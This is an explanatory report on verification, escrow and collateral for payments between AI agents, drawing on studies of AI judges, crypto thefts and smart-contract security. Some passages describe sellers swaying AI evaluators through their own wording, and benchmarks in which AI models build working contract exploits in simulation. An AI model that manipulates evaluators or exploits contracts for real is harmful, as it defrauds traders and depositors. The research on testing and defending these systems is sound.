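Even simple checks cost money. In *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had a smart contract recompute the hashes of four documents of about 6,000 to 42,000 bytes. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and the check used 3 to 21 times as much gas as recording an evaluator's approval.

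A program can also reject correct work because of its format. The same researchers asked eight AI models to hash documents. All 64 attempts produced the right result, but nine final answers did not follow the required format, so a strict contract would have refunded the buyer in those cases. One small model gave eight of the nine. A more lenient rule that extracted the answer from the surrounding text recovered all nine.

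### Twelve systems without full support

The paper, from October 2026, is a systematization, meaning that it assesses existing systems against a common list of requirements. Sun and colleagues chose 12 systems and standards for trade between agents, including ERC-8004, ERC-8183, AP2, x402, MPP and A402. Three of the requirements concern the evaluator's decision:

| Requirement | Full support | Support with extra conditions | No support | Does not apply |
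|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad work does not get approved | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Good work can get approved in time, at a reasonable cost | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Others can check the evidence behind the decision | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The zeros make the systems look worse than they are, because three of the five with no support in the first row (AP2, x402 and MPP) only handle payments. An extra condition might be trusting a chip maker, which many buyers would accept. Of the five general techniques the researchers also examined, only zero-knowledge proofs fully met the first requirement. These proofs show cryptographically that a stated computation gave a stated result, and they meet the requirement only for that computation.

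Sun and colleagues then tested different ways of combining checking and payment in a simulation where a seller does a job for 10 units of money. The eight set-ups varied in whether the contract paid before or after checking, whether a program could check the job, and whether payment happened on the same blockchain as the check. They ran each set-up under 15 conditions and seven versions of the rules, for a total of 840 runs. The conditions included an honest trade, a silent evaluator, a wrongful rejection and an approval attached to the wrong task.

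The seller had done the job properly in 11 of the conditions. For list-sorting jobs, the original rules gave the seller a usable approval in only four of these. Letting the seller run the checking program itself when the evaluator did not respond or wrongly rejected the work raised this to six. In the other five, an evaluator had approved the work, but the approval had expired, had an invalid signature, or named the wrong task, output or test. The seller still went unpaid in these cases because the new rule did not cover faulty approvals.

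To find out whether the choice of list mattered, the researchers repeated part of the experiment with all 364 lists of up to five numbers drawn from −1, 0 and 1. Across these 11,648 additional runs, the pattern of failures was the same for every list, so the failures came from the handover between checking and paying, not from the sorting.

They also ran ERC-8183's published escrow code on a private test blockchain, using the hashing task:

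| Who can approve | Bad work paid | Good work paid |
|---|---|---|
| The named evaluator, as it likes | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The named evaluator, if a program confirms the result | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| Anyone, including the seller, if a program confirms the result | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The researchers scripted the evaluator's mistakes, so the first row shows what the contract allows, not how often evaluators make mistakes. The second row shows that even a perfect test doesn't help a seller if the evaluator never runs it. Giving the seller access to the test solved both problems, but only because the task had a test.

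### The buyer, or somebody it names

A report or a design needs a judge. The buyer is the cheapest one, since it knows what it wanted and will read the work anyway, but it also gets its money back if it rejects the work. A seller might accept that risk for a 32-cent job, where one unfair refusal hardly matters, but not for a $10,000 one.

An ERC-8183 evaluator locks up no collateral, so even if it is a third party with no interest in the outcome, a dishonest seller can buy its approval for about what the evaluator's future business is worth. If a new evaluator expects to earn $50 in that role, a bribe of $51 could release $10,000 from escrow.

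Evaluators could post bonds too. Suppose that a job needs t approvals, that an evaluator which approves bad work loses its bond b with probability q, and that the seller gains g from the fraud. Sun and colleagues show that bribery stops paying when

b > g / (tq)

With three evaluators, a 50% chance of a penalty and $10,000 at stake, each bond must exceed $6,667. If the chance of a penalty is only 1%, each must exceed $333,333. For a design or a forecast, there may be no evidence that could prove an approval wrong, and then no bond is large enough. If only wrongful approvals are penalized, evaluators have a reason to reject anything doubtful.

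A buyer could look for an evaluator with a good record, but the record may contain little useful information. ERC-8183 does not require the seller to submit a hash of its work, so a good file and a useless one can produce the same blockchain entry. Sun and colleagues read 219 feedback documents linked from ERC-8004's registry and found no job number in any of the places they checked.

### Juries and token votes

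Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, leaves the decision to a jury. It draws jurors in proportion to the tokens they have staked, so splitting a stake among 100 accounts gives no extra influence. Packing a jury is therefore expensive. A party with a quarter of all the staked tokens has only about a 16% chance of filling at least two of three seats. As in PACT, jurors on the losing side forfeit part of their stake. This penalizes disagreement rather than error, so a juror who expects the others to decide a case wrongly can expect to lose money by voting correctly.

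UMA, another blockchain service, starts by assuming that a claim is true. Its best-known customer is Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Fortune (2024) explains that somebody proposes an outcome there, and anyone can challenge it within two hours by posting a bond. UMA's token holders can vote on disputes. PACT's challenge period works much the same way. This approach is cheap because most trades would never need a judge. But it depends on somebody honest who is watching, can recognise bad work and has the money for a bond.

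In March 2025, Polymarket bettors had about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the Trump administration before April. Within two days, the odds of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100%, and the market settled on "yes" although Ukraine had not officially agreed, according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025). Users accused a large holder of UMA tokens of swinging the vote on the outcome.

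Accounts of that holder differ. ForkLog relayed a journalist's post that said the holder had 5 million tokens in three accounts, or 25% of the votes. Cryptonewz (2025) named a voter with about 1.3 million tokens, one of the five largest stakers. Even a quarter of the votes cannot win alone, so other holders must have voted "yes" too, perhaps because they expected that side to win.

Polymarket called the case "unprecedented" and conceded that the market had settled too soon, with no deal confirmed. It promised better monitoring. But it denied that this was a "market failure" that called for refunds, and it stood by UMA's voting process, Cryptonewz reported. UMA's supporters said there had been no attack.

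A far larger dispute followed in July 2025, when about $200 million depended on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. The BBC and the New York Post had called his late June outfit a suit. The market first settled on "yes", but after a challenge UMA's voters changed it to "no". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* notes that both rulings drew claims of manipulation. There was a reasonable case for "no". Bankless pointed out that an identical market in May had settled that way when Zelensky wore a similar black outfit.

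One prominent bettor argued that UMA's penalties encourage voters to side with the expected majority whatever the facts are (*'This Isn't Decentralized,' Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy's Suit Controversy Unfolds*). Staked juries have the same weakness. But even voters with no such pressure might have split over whether Zelenskyy wore a suit, because the bettors had never agreed on what counted as one. A buyer that orders a "professional" design can likewise end up disagreeing with the seller about whether the delivered design is professional.

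Most trades between agents are too small for anyone to buy tokens to sway the vote on a dispute. If the dispute is over a $10 dataset, though, few voters would bother to open the file.

### Proof that a task ran

Some designers want to replace opinions with cryptographic evidence. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, propose an escrow that pays only after receiving what they call a proof of task execution. Suppose an agent sells a market report. The proof would combine several records:

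- TLSNotary, a cryptographic tool, shows what passed between the agent and each website or model it used.
- A signed report from trusted hardware shows that the agent's program ran inside the protected area.
- A signed token ties hashes of the inputs and outputs to that particular agent.

Validators check these records, and the escrow contract then releases the money. The amount of checking rises with the price. For payments below $10, which would include most x402 payments, the system may accept a simple receipt instead of the full proof. From $10 to $1,000 it requires the full proof, and above $1,000 it adds more witnesses or a period for challenges.

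These records could show that the agent visited 20 websites and delivered exactly what the promised model wrote, but as with A402, they could not show that the report was right. The model may have misread a table, or the agent may have chosen poor websites. A seller could even meet every condition by doing only the work needed to produce the required records.

Proof of execution is enough when execution is what the buyer wanted. If the job is to place an order with a shop, the shop's receipt proves the work was done. Goenka and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that manages investments and earns its fee if the trades match the approved plan. Matching trades show that the agent followed the plan, but not that the plan was good.

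Goenka and colleagues acknowledge that "lazy" or "hallucinated" work could get past their checks. They have published a design and an analysis of four kinds of attack, but no measurements. As future work, they suggest adding AI models to judge whether the result matches what the buyer meant.

### How well AI judges do

Sun and colleagues tested 14 AI models as evaluators. Each model scored answers to 120 requests that people had already rated for helpfulness. By the human ratings, 48 answers were good enough and 72 were not. The results for four models from the Qwen family show the difficulty:

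| Judge | Bad answers approved, of 72 | Good answers not approved, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The stricter judges protected buyers better and left more good sellers unpaid. Another model, GLM-5.3, gave no usable verdict on 39 of the 120 answers, nearly always because it reached its text limit before finishing. ERC-8183 refunds the buyer if there is no verdict by the deadline, so a seller could lose its fee because the judge reached that limit.

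The researchers then passed the verdicts through an ERC-8183 escrow. All 3,840 settlements did exactly what the verdicts required, including the wrong ones.

These figures don't show how often AI judges would fail in a real market. The sample had equal numbers of answers at each of five ratings, while a real market might have far fewer bad ones. A person's rating of how helpful an answer is also differs from a judgment that work met the terms of a contract. Most of the Qwen judges were small, and stronger models may do better.

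Adding judges did not help much. The researchers formed committees from eight of the models and let the majority decide. The median committee approved 44 or 45 bad answers, whether it had one, three, five or seven members. This is partly because five of the eight models approved more than half of the bad answers on their own. Models can also make the same mistakes. Of the 19 bad answers that Qwen3.5 9B approved, Google's Gemma 4 E4B approved 17 and gave no usable vote on the other two.

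Shared mistakes limit what a committee can add. If ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors, then n judges reduce random error only as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between judges is 0.5, seven judges are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under two. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of seven independent judges would be wrong about 3% of the time. Sun and colleagues show that at a correlation of 0.5, a committee of such judges can be wrong at least 10% of the time, however large it is.

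AI judges might also be open to persuasion, since the seller often writes part of what they read. Sun and colleagues assume, based on other people's experiments with models that shop and negotiate, that a message can shift a model's bid or verdict by up to some amount while the facts stay the same. They calculate that in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a seller that can talk every bidder up by $1 collects $1 more, and the same bidder wins. They also find that if somebody can push bidders in opposite directions by up to $1 each, the item may go to a buyer that values it up to $2 less than the best one does. By the same logic, a little persuasion could get a report accepted when it falls just short of the pass mark.

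Larger bonds don't protect against a seller that can mislead every judge at once, because it has no need to bribe any of them. The researchers propose fixing the decision rule in advance and giving the judge only verified facts in a set format, without the seller's own words. This works for a sorted list but is much harder for a report, where the seller's words are the product.

In October 2026 Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, described a project for the company's blockchain, Arc, in which AI jurors or arbitrators and human arbitrators would review disputed work and decide whether to release the payment. The plan also includes staking. Allaire did not say that the project was running yet, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*. Human arbitrators are less likely to share the AI arbitrators'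 blind spots, but an hour of their time costs more than most of these trades are worth.

### Running the work again

Another way to settle a dispute is to have other sellers repeat the job. Zhao (2026) tried this in *SYLVA*, a November preprint, on invoices that pass through four agents, which in turn convert the currency, work out the tariff, set aside a reserve for risk, and produce the payment. Each agent posts a stake. The buyer only has to say whether the finished invoice was accepted, which it can see without knowing the tariff rules.

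If the buyer reports a failure, at least three other staked agents redo each disputed step from the recorded input. This clears any agent that received bad figures but handled them correctly. The agent that made the mistake pays the buyer a penalty, which is 25 times its fee in the blockchain version. The innocent agents and the ones that redid the work still get paid, so the buyer has little to gain from a false complaint.

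Zhao compared SYLVA with blaming all four agents for every failure. Under shared blame, an agent that never makes a mistake ends up with a negative score once the others spoil more than half the jobs. In a simulated market of 64 agents, shared blame wrongly penalized good specialists 21.7% of the time, versus 2.0% under SYLVA. Buyers stopped choosing the specialists, and the share of invoices completed correctly fell from 83.4% to 13.7%.

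When a real language model did the work in a smaller market, shared blame still produced nearly seven times as many false penalties. But completion barely changed, because the specialists' rivals were too weak to replace them.

In the test with the real model, SYLVA completed 98.3% of invoices, compared with 45.6% for a fixed job assignment and none for a single model. The comparison with the single model is unfair because it wasn't given the private tariff rates. The step-by-step checks in these large tests were also simulated, by a program that had access to the right answers. The version with real peers and real slashing has run only on a test network, in 19 transactions.

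Having peers repeat the work can also punish the wrong agent. Suppose a tariff changes overnight and only one agent has updated its rules. If a buyer disputes that agent's work, three peers still using the old rate will wrongly outvote it. Zhao acknowledges that the vote lags behind such changes until more peers update or decline to answer.

The blockchain version slashes an agent's collateral when at least two-thirds of its peers produce the same output hash and the agent's hash differs. This works for a tariff, which has one right answer. But two honest analysts wouldn't write the same market report word for word, so their hashes wouldn't match, and the buyer would have to ask someone to judge the work.

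## Is the money safe where it is held?

Escrow holds the money while a buyer and seller wait for a verdict, and a fair verdict is of little use if the money is gone by then. Depositors have lost cryptocurrency in four main ways: the contract's code had a flaw, a bridge between two blockchains failed, thieves stole keys or tricked the people who used them, or the holder kept the money.

### Flaws in the code

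The best-known case is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 somebody used a flaw in its withdrawal code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million. The fund's rules stopped the thief from moving the ether onward for about four weeks, during which most of Ethereum's users agreed to run a new version of the ledger that moved it to a contract where investors could collect it. Investors got nearly everything back, but only because Ethereum's users overrode a contract whose code had allowed the theft. Ethereum has not reversed a theft this way since, and traders making 32-cent purchases have little reason to expect it to do so for them.

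Balancer, a blockchain application for trading cryptocurrencies, lost more than $120 million in November 2025. Xiao, Killian and colleagues trace the loss to a calculation that rounded in the wrong direction, which let an attacker withdraw other users' funds. Several security firms had audited Balancer's code. Rescuers recovered roughly $28 million, and most of the rest was permanently lost.

These two are unusually large. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, sorted 541 thefts from smart contracts between 2020 and 2026 by what was wrong with the code:

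| Flaw | Share of thefts |
|---|---|
| The contract's own arithmetic or bookkeeping was wrong | 32% |
| The contract relied on a price that an attacker could distort | 23% |
| Somebody could do things that only the owner should have been able to do | 18% |
| The contract accepted harmful input without checking it | 17% |
| Outsiders could call the contract again before it had finished updating its records, as with The DAO | 9% |

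The median thief made $49,000, but the mean was $2.1 million because a few thefts were enormous.

### Bridges

An agent with money on one blockchain may need to pay a seller on another. A bridge lets it do so by locking tokens on the first blockchain and issuing matching ones on the second. Because all the locked tokens are held in one place, stealing from a bridge can be very lucrative.

Bridges have failed through both bad code and stolen access. In February 2022, a flaw in the Wormhole bridge let an attacker create about $320 million of unbacked tokens. Jump Crypto, the trading firm that backed Wormhole, covered the loss with its own money. A month later, thieves took $625 million from Ronin Network, the blockchain behind the game Axie Infinity. According to Fortune (2023), North Korean hackers had slipped malicious code to employees of the game's developer, Sky Mavis. American authorities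 later seized about $30 million of the stolen money, and Sky Mavis raised money from investors to repay users.

Both sets of users got their money back from a company that could afford to pay, so their protection was a form of credit. A bridge with no rich backer would have left them with the loss.

### Keys and the people who use them

Anyone who controls the right cryptographic key, including a thief, can move money held on a blockchain. In February 2025 thieves took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit's cold wallet, which keeps its keys offline, but they did not need to steal a key. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) explains that they had compromised the software Bybit used to sign transfers, so staff approved a transfer that was not what it seemed. Bybit covered its customers' losses. COIN360 reports that, according to security firms, the thieves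 had laundered more than $1 billion of the stolen money.

Binance, another exchange, lost over four times as much on 29 October 2026. Its *Security Incident Update* the next day said that an attacker had probably used an engineer's compromised laptop to submit withdrawals, and that Binance had found no sign of a leaked private key. Binance later said the attack also involved a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). The thieves emptied wallets on ten blockchains, mostly within about 20 minutes.

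Most agents pay in stablecoins, which the issuing company can freeze after a theft. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and that Circle froze another $823 million three minutes later. Together they froze about 28% of the total stolen. Nobody can freeze ether or bitcoin, and the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in those. A thief who stole stablecoins from an escrow could escape a freeze by changing them into ether first.

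By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026). Binance had already replaced 98% of the missing assets. Binance (2026) said the money came from its emergency fund for users, part of an insurance fund for its futures market, and its own treasury. Binance had enough money to do this, but an escrow contract has only the traders' money, so if somebody empties it, nothing is left to repay them.

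In a survey of AI agents that work with blockchains, Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) point out that these agents often need their users' private keys, which makes the agents a target. A thief who takes an agent's key can spend whatever the agent can spend.

### Holders who keep the money

Darknet markets are probably the closest thing so far to a market of anonymous traders with no courts. They sell mostly illegal goods, buyers and sellers hide their names, and the operators hold each payment in escrow until the goods arrive. Escrow protects buyers well enough from individual sellers, but not from the operators, who are also anonymous.

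In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest of these markets, shut it down and disappeared with about $12 million of their customers' bitcoin. In April 2019 the operators of Wall Street Market took about $11 million in much the same way. German police arrested three suspects within days, but users of an illegal market had little hope of a refund.

Klein and Leffler's condition for honest sellers explains why a market's operators are tempted to steal the money they hold. Suppose a market takes a 3% fee and holds an average of one week's sales in escrow. The escrow is then worth about 33 weeks of fees. If the operators expect the police to close the market within that time, they would make more by stealing the escrow than by staying open. People trust a legitimate escrow company with more money because it expects to last longer and its owners can be identified and found.

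A smart contract can remove the operator, but only if nobody has special powers over it. Many contracts let a developer replace the code, who can then take the money as easily as Evolution's operators did. Huang and colleagues classify deliberate back doors as access-control flaws. Before putting $10 into an escrow contract, an agent should check who can change the code as well as what the code does now.

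### How much goes missing

Cryptocurrency thefts totaled nearly $4 billion in 2022, Fortune reported. The analysis firm Chainalysis put the total at about $1.8 billion in 2023, $2.2 billion in 2024 and $3.4 billion in 2025. Two thefts attributed to North Korea took $577 million in the first four months of 2026. The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026) reports that this was 76% of the total but only 3% of the incidents, which implies that about $760 million was stolen in those months. Adding the $6.34 billion Binance theft brings the 2026 total to at least $7.1 billion, nearly 90% of it from that one theft.

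Compromised keys and deceived staff account for much more of the stolen money than bad code does. Chainalysis attributed about 44% of the 2024 losses to compromised keys, and the Bybit theft alone made up a similar share in 2025. The contract thefts that Huang and colleagues collected total $1.1 billion over about six years.

A loss total is hard to judge without the amount of money that was at risk. Huang and colleagues say that financial applications on Ethereum and similar blockchains hold tens of billions of dollars. Thefts of about $180 million a year would be a little under 0.4% of that money if the average was $50 billion, and 0.9% if it was $20 billion. The true rate is probably higher, because the collection leaves out thefts that nobody reproduced or could put a price on.

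Even if theft took 2% of held funds a year, a buyer with $10 in escrow for a day would lose about a twentieth of a cent on average. A seller that keeps a $30 stake locked all year would lose an average of 60 cents. Theft is therefore a much bigger cost for long-lived collateral than for a short escrow.

But most contracts lose nothing in a given year, and a few lose nearly everything they hold, so a thousand sellers with stakes in the same contract could all lose them on the same day. The average loss rate also comes from applications whose code many people had already attacked or studied, so a new escrow contract for agents might have a higher one.

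### How well AI agents find and use the flaws

AI could raise these rates by making it cheaper to search for flaws. In December 2025 Xiao and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, tested ten models on 405 contracts that thieves had robbed, using copies of the blockchain so that no real money moved. The models produced working attacks on 207. Some might have read about the thefts in training, so the researchers separately examined 34 contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Together, three models succeeded on 19 of these and took a simulated $4.6 million, though two contracts accounted for 92% of that.

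The researchers also had two models search 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. The search with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract and about $1,740 per flaw found, so it barely made a profit. At those prices, a contract holding much less than $1,740 was hardly worth searching for, but prices have been falling. The computing needed for a successful attack fell by about two thirds over six months.

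The amount stolen from a contract depended mainly on how much it held, not on how complicated its code was. A simple escrow contract that holds a lot of money is therefore still worth attacking, and it is safe only if its code is correct.

OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec published the benchmark EVMbench in February 2026. It uses flaws that human reviewers had found in contests, and the best agent exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. The EVMbench paper concluded that finding flaws was the hard part. In March, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) disputed this after testing agents on 22 thefts that happened after all the models had been released. The best agent spotted the flaw in 65% of the cases it was graded on, but none of the five agents produced a profitable attack in any of them.

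That result was soon out of date. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026) tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then open only to selected organisations, on 12 contracts robbed since January. The model exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. In June, Huang and colleagues tested agents on 200 past thefts, and the best agent took, on average, 43.7% of what the real thief had made.

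The set-ups explain some of the disagreement:

| Test | Help and attempts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, December 2025 | Source code and plenty of starting money, eight attempts | 19 of 34 contracts, by three models together |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | No hints, up to six hours, and the agent had to gather the information and tokens it needed | 0 of 22 |
| Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 | Eight attempts | 12 of 12 |
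| Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | Told what kind of flaw it was and where, repeated attempts within 30 minutes | 43.7% of the original profit, on average |

Claude Opus 4.5 had already succeeded on 13 of 20 recent contracts in December, so the zero in March probably reflects the conditions more than the models' abilities. Peng and Zhou also have ties to BlockSec, a security firm that would lose business if AI could replace human auditors. Anthropic, by contrast, benefits if its models look capable. But its test used thefts that happened after the models' training data ended, and a simulated theft either makes money or doesn't, which leaves little room for generous grading.

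Repairing flawed contracts is harder for AI agents than stealing from them. Huang and colleagues gave agents 94 flawed contracts and asked for fixes that stopped the original theft while still letting ordinary customers use the contract. The best overall configuration succeeded 23.4% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped the theft in 98.9% of cases but kept the contract working in only 1.1%, mostly because its fixes locked everybody out.

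At least 70% of the 541 robbed contracts could not have been repaired, even with a perfect fix, because only 153 were built so that somebody could replace the code. A trader has to choose between a contract that nobody can repair and one whose developer can change the rules, including who gets the money.

### Audits and alarms

Developers usually pay a security firm to read the code before launch. *AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri) describes a test in which one such firm, Dedaub, had AI agents audit eight contracts that its own staff had audited earlier. The original reports listed 61 serious bugs. In the latest run, published in November 2026, the agents together found 32, including 6 of the 8 critical ones but only 15 of the 39 rated medium. Most of the bugs they missed were errors in business logic, accounting, or what the contract was supposed to do. Balancer's rounding error was a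 bug of this kind.

The agents have improved quickly. On the six contracts written in Solidity, the typical agent found 45% of the serious bugs, up from 23% in June. The agents also found 16 serious bugs that Dedaub's auditors had missed. A single request to a leading model cost about $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code, cheap enough that any developer of an escrow contract should make one. Mansouri still argues that AI cannot do an audit alone. Dedaub has an interest in that conclusion because it sells audits, but the argument is good. An auditor has to find every flaw in a particular contract, while a thief needs only one flaw in any contract. If a contract has three serious bugs and each has an independent 73% chance of being caught, the auditor finds all three only 39% of the time.

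An alarm can help if an audit misses something. *TxBench* (2026) tested whether four language models could recognise theft from a transaction's technical record, without examples to learn from. The test had 91 attacks and 102 legitimate transactions. The best model caught 51% of the attacks on contract code. None caught any of the 14 thefts that used compromised keys, because most of those looked like ordinary transfers. Stronger models might catch more of the contract attacks, but no model can identify a theft from the record alone if the record looks the same as an ordinary transfer's.

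The record doesn't show whether the owner asked for a transfer, but the owner knows, and a delay gives it time to act. If a contract announces every large withdrawal a day in advance, the owner can cancel any it didn't order. The DAO's investors got their ether back because the fund's rules included a waiting period. A day's delay would be too long for a 32-cent purchase but reasonable for the return of a $30 stake that has been locked for months. Somebody has to watch the announcements, though, and whoever has the power to cancel could misuse it to hold up honest withdrawals.

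An escrow can be capped so that it refuses new jobs once it holds, for example, $1,000. At the 2025 prices, searching it for flaws would then cost more than the theft brought in. If traders open many small escrows that run the same code, a cap protects them only if it covers the total held in all of them, because a thief who finds a flaw in one can use it on the rest. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million and GPT-5 took $1.12 million using the same flaw, because Opus 4.5 attacked many of the contracts and pools that shared it.

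### What a proof can cover

Audits and tests can miss mistakes. Formal verification is meant to rule them out with a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program always has a stated property. It used to take far too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

AI may lower the cost of verifying code. Language models can write both code and proofs, and because a computer checks every step of a proof, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Such a proof might show that no input up to a set size can make a program crash with a memory error.

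Escrow contracts should be good candidates for formal proof because they are short, and ERC-8183 allows a job only six states. Somebody could try to prove that the contract always holds enough to cover every funded job, and that each job's money leaves only once and goes only to the parties the job names. Such a proof would rule out a class of thefts, including ones that no auditor had thought of.

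In 2020, the company Runtime Verification proved that the contract that collects deposits for Ethereum's staking system matched its specification. The contract has since taken in tens of millions of ether without a theft. But it has no function for paying money out, which makes it much easier to protect than an escrow.

A proof covers only the properties its writers state. A proof that a program never crashes would not have helped Balancer, whose contract ran without crashing but rounded the wrong way. Its developers would have needed to state and prove that no sequence of trades can leave a user with more than it is owed. Stating such a property is fairly easy for a simple escrow, but much harder for an exchange or any other contract whose intended behaviour depends on market prices.

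The proof is also limited to the main contract's code. ERC-8183's optional hooks are separate programs, so each one needs its own proof. The main proof also doesn't cover the stablecoin, whose issuer can freeze the contract's balance. If the developer can replace the contract's code, the new version needs a new proof.

Most of the money lost in the largest thefts was taken through valid instructions that the systems carried out correctly. Even a perfect proof that the code was correct would not have stopped the transfer that Bybit's staff approved. The same could happen to an ERC-8183 escrow, where the evaluator's address alone decides every job assigned to it. A thief with the evaluator's key could take on jobs as a seller, deliver nothing and approve its own payments, and the contract would pay out as proved.

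## How much collateral is enough, and what does it cost?

Even if the code is sound and nobody steals a key, the buyer has to decide how large a deposit to require. A dishonest seller will cheat and accept the loss if the deposit is too small, and honest sellers may turn down the job if it is too large.

### The deterrence rule

When a cheat gains $10 and has an even chance of being caught, the stake has to exceed $20, as in the earlier example. More generally, let g be the gain from cheating, S the stake and p the chance that somebody proves the fraud. If the seller keeps the gain even when caught, deterrence requires

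S > g / p

If being caught also costs the seller the gain, which happens when the payment is still in escrow, a smaller stake is enough:

S > g(1 − p) / p

*ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposed accountability system for supply chains, starts from the smaller figure but treats the larger as the safer one to design for. The two always differ by exactly g. For a $10 gain, they work out like this:

| Chance that somebody proves the fraud | Stake needed if the cheat loses the $10 | Stake needed if the cheat keeps the $10 |
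|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.11 | $11.11 |
| 50% | $10 | $20 |
| 33% | $20.30 | $30.30 |
| 10% | $90 | $100 |
| 1% | $990 | $1,000 |

Escrow reduces the stake a seller must post by nine tenths when fraud is nearly always caught, but the reduction shrinks to almost nothing when fraud is rarely caught. If fraud can be proved only 1% of the time, a seller would have to lock up $1,000 to make a $10 theft unattractive.

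Nobody knows p, the chance of proof, in advance. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, puts it between 0.33 and 0.67 for one of its levels of checking. For a $10 gain, the stake would be about $30 at the low end of that range and about $15 at the high end. For manipulating the timing of work, its estimates of p run from roughly zero under light checks to over 0.90 under strict ones. Better checking can be a cheap substitute for collateral, since raising p from 10% to 50% cuts the stake for the same $10 gain from $100 to $20.

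Several checkers help if they work independently. Two that each have a 33% chance of noticing a fraud have a 55% chance between them, which lowers the required stake from about $30 to $18. They help less if they make the same mistakes, as AI judges often do. If the checkers cover for the seller, fraud is less likely to be caught and the stake has to rise. *ECO/CPO-DAG* deals with this by assuming that at least one observer is honest.

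The gain from cheating also has to include every sale that the same stake backs. A seller with $30 locked up looks safe to each of 100 buyers paying $10, but it can take $1,000 by cheating them all at once.

### More business, more to steal

This is the problem that Gatta and colleagues set out to model. A good record brings an agent more customers, so it has more to lose by cheating, but it also has more of other people's money within reach. Their model uses these quantities:

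- v is the money the agent handles in one period. It rises with the agent's score and with the length of its record.
- θ is the share of v that the agent could steal.
- f is the fee it earns for honest work, as a share of v.
- κᴿ is the cost of getting back into business after cheating.
- κˢ is the stake, as a share of v.
- a is what it costs to keep one dollar locked up for one period.

An agent that cheats gains θv and loses its stake and the re-entry cost. An honest one earns its fee, less the cost of the locked money. Over a single period, the two come out equal when

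κˢ = (θ − f − κᴿ/v) / (1 − a)

Suppose an agent handles $1,000, could steal half of it, earns a 5% fee, and would pay $50 (another 5%) to start again after cheating. Locking up money costs 2% per period. To make cheating no more profitable than honest work, the stake has to be (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.05) / 0.98, or about 0.41 of the money handled. With $408 at stake, cheating earns $500 − $408 − $50 = $42, and honest work earns the $50 fee minus about $8 for the locked money, which is also about $42.

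If the agent's business grows to $10,000 and starting again still costs $50, the share rises to about 0.45 and the stake to $4,541. A deposit that was once large enough can therefore become too small as the agent's business grows. Gatta and colleagues calculate the threshold for an agent with a perfect and fully established reputation, since that agent handles the most business.

The formula assumes that an agent that cheats always loses its stake. If theft is proven only half the time, the required stake is about 83% of the money handled. The formula also ignores the cost of doing the work well. If theft is always proven but honest work takes effort worth 3% of v, the required stake rises to 44%.

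The biggest omission, though, makes the threshold too high, because an agent that cheats usually gives up future income. Let β be what a dollar next period is worth to the agent today. At β = 0.95, a 5% fee earned forever is worth 100% of one period's business, far more than the 50% the agent could steal, so a stronger reputation makes cheating less attractive. At β = 0.85, the same fees are worth only 33%, and a stronger reputation makes cheating more attractive. This result holds when reputations change slowly, and it resembles Klein and Leffler's condition for honest sellers.

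Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically for an agent that could steal 70% and earned 6%, with a re-entry cost of 5% at full reputation. Without a stake, only agents with strong reputations cheated. A 30% stake removed the incentive to cheat at every level of reputation, whereas the one-period formula gives 61% for the same inputs. Cheating was profitable more often when the agent could keep its old name and part of its record. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured θ or κᴿ for real agents.

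### What locked money costs

The $30 stake on a $10 dataset is cheap to hold if the seller can borrow cheaply and the complaint period is short. At 5% a year, locking it up for 30 days costs about 12 cents. A young firm that borrows at 30% would pay about 74 cents, over 7% of the dataset's price.

A larger stake can also make cheating more tempting for an agent that does a lot of business, because keeping the stake locked can cost more than forfeiting it. Suppose the discount factor β is 0.99 and the cost per locked dollar, a, is 2 cents per period. Keeping a dollar locked for ever then costs $2 in today's money, while forfeiting it costs $1 once. Gatta and colleagues show that the effect can appear when a exceeds 1 − β. With these numbers, it applies to agents that handle more than 99 times as much business as a newcomer, provided a newcomer would also find it worthwhile to cheat.

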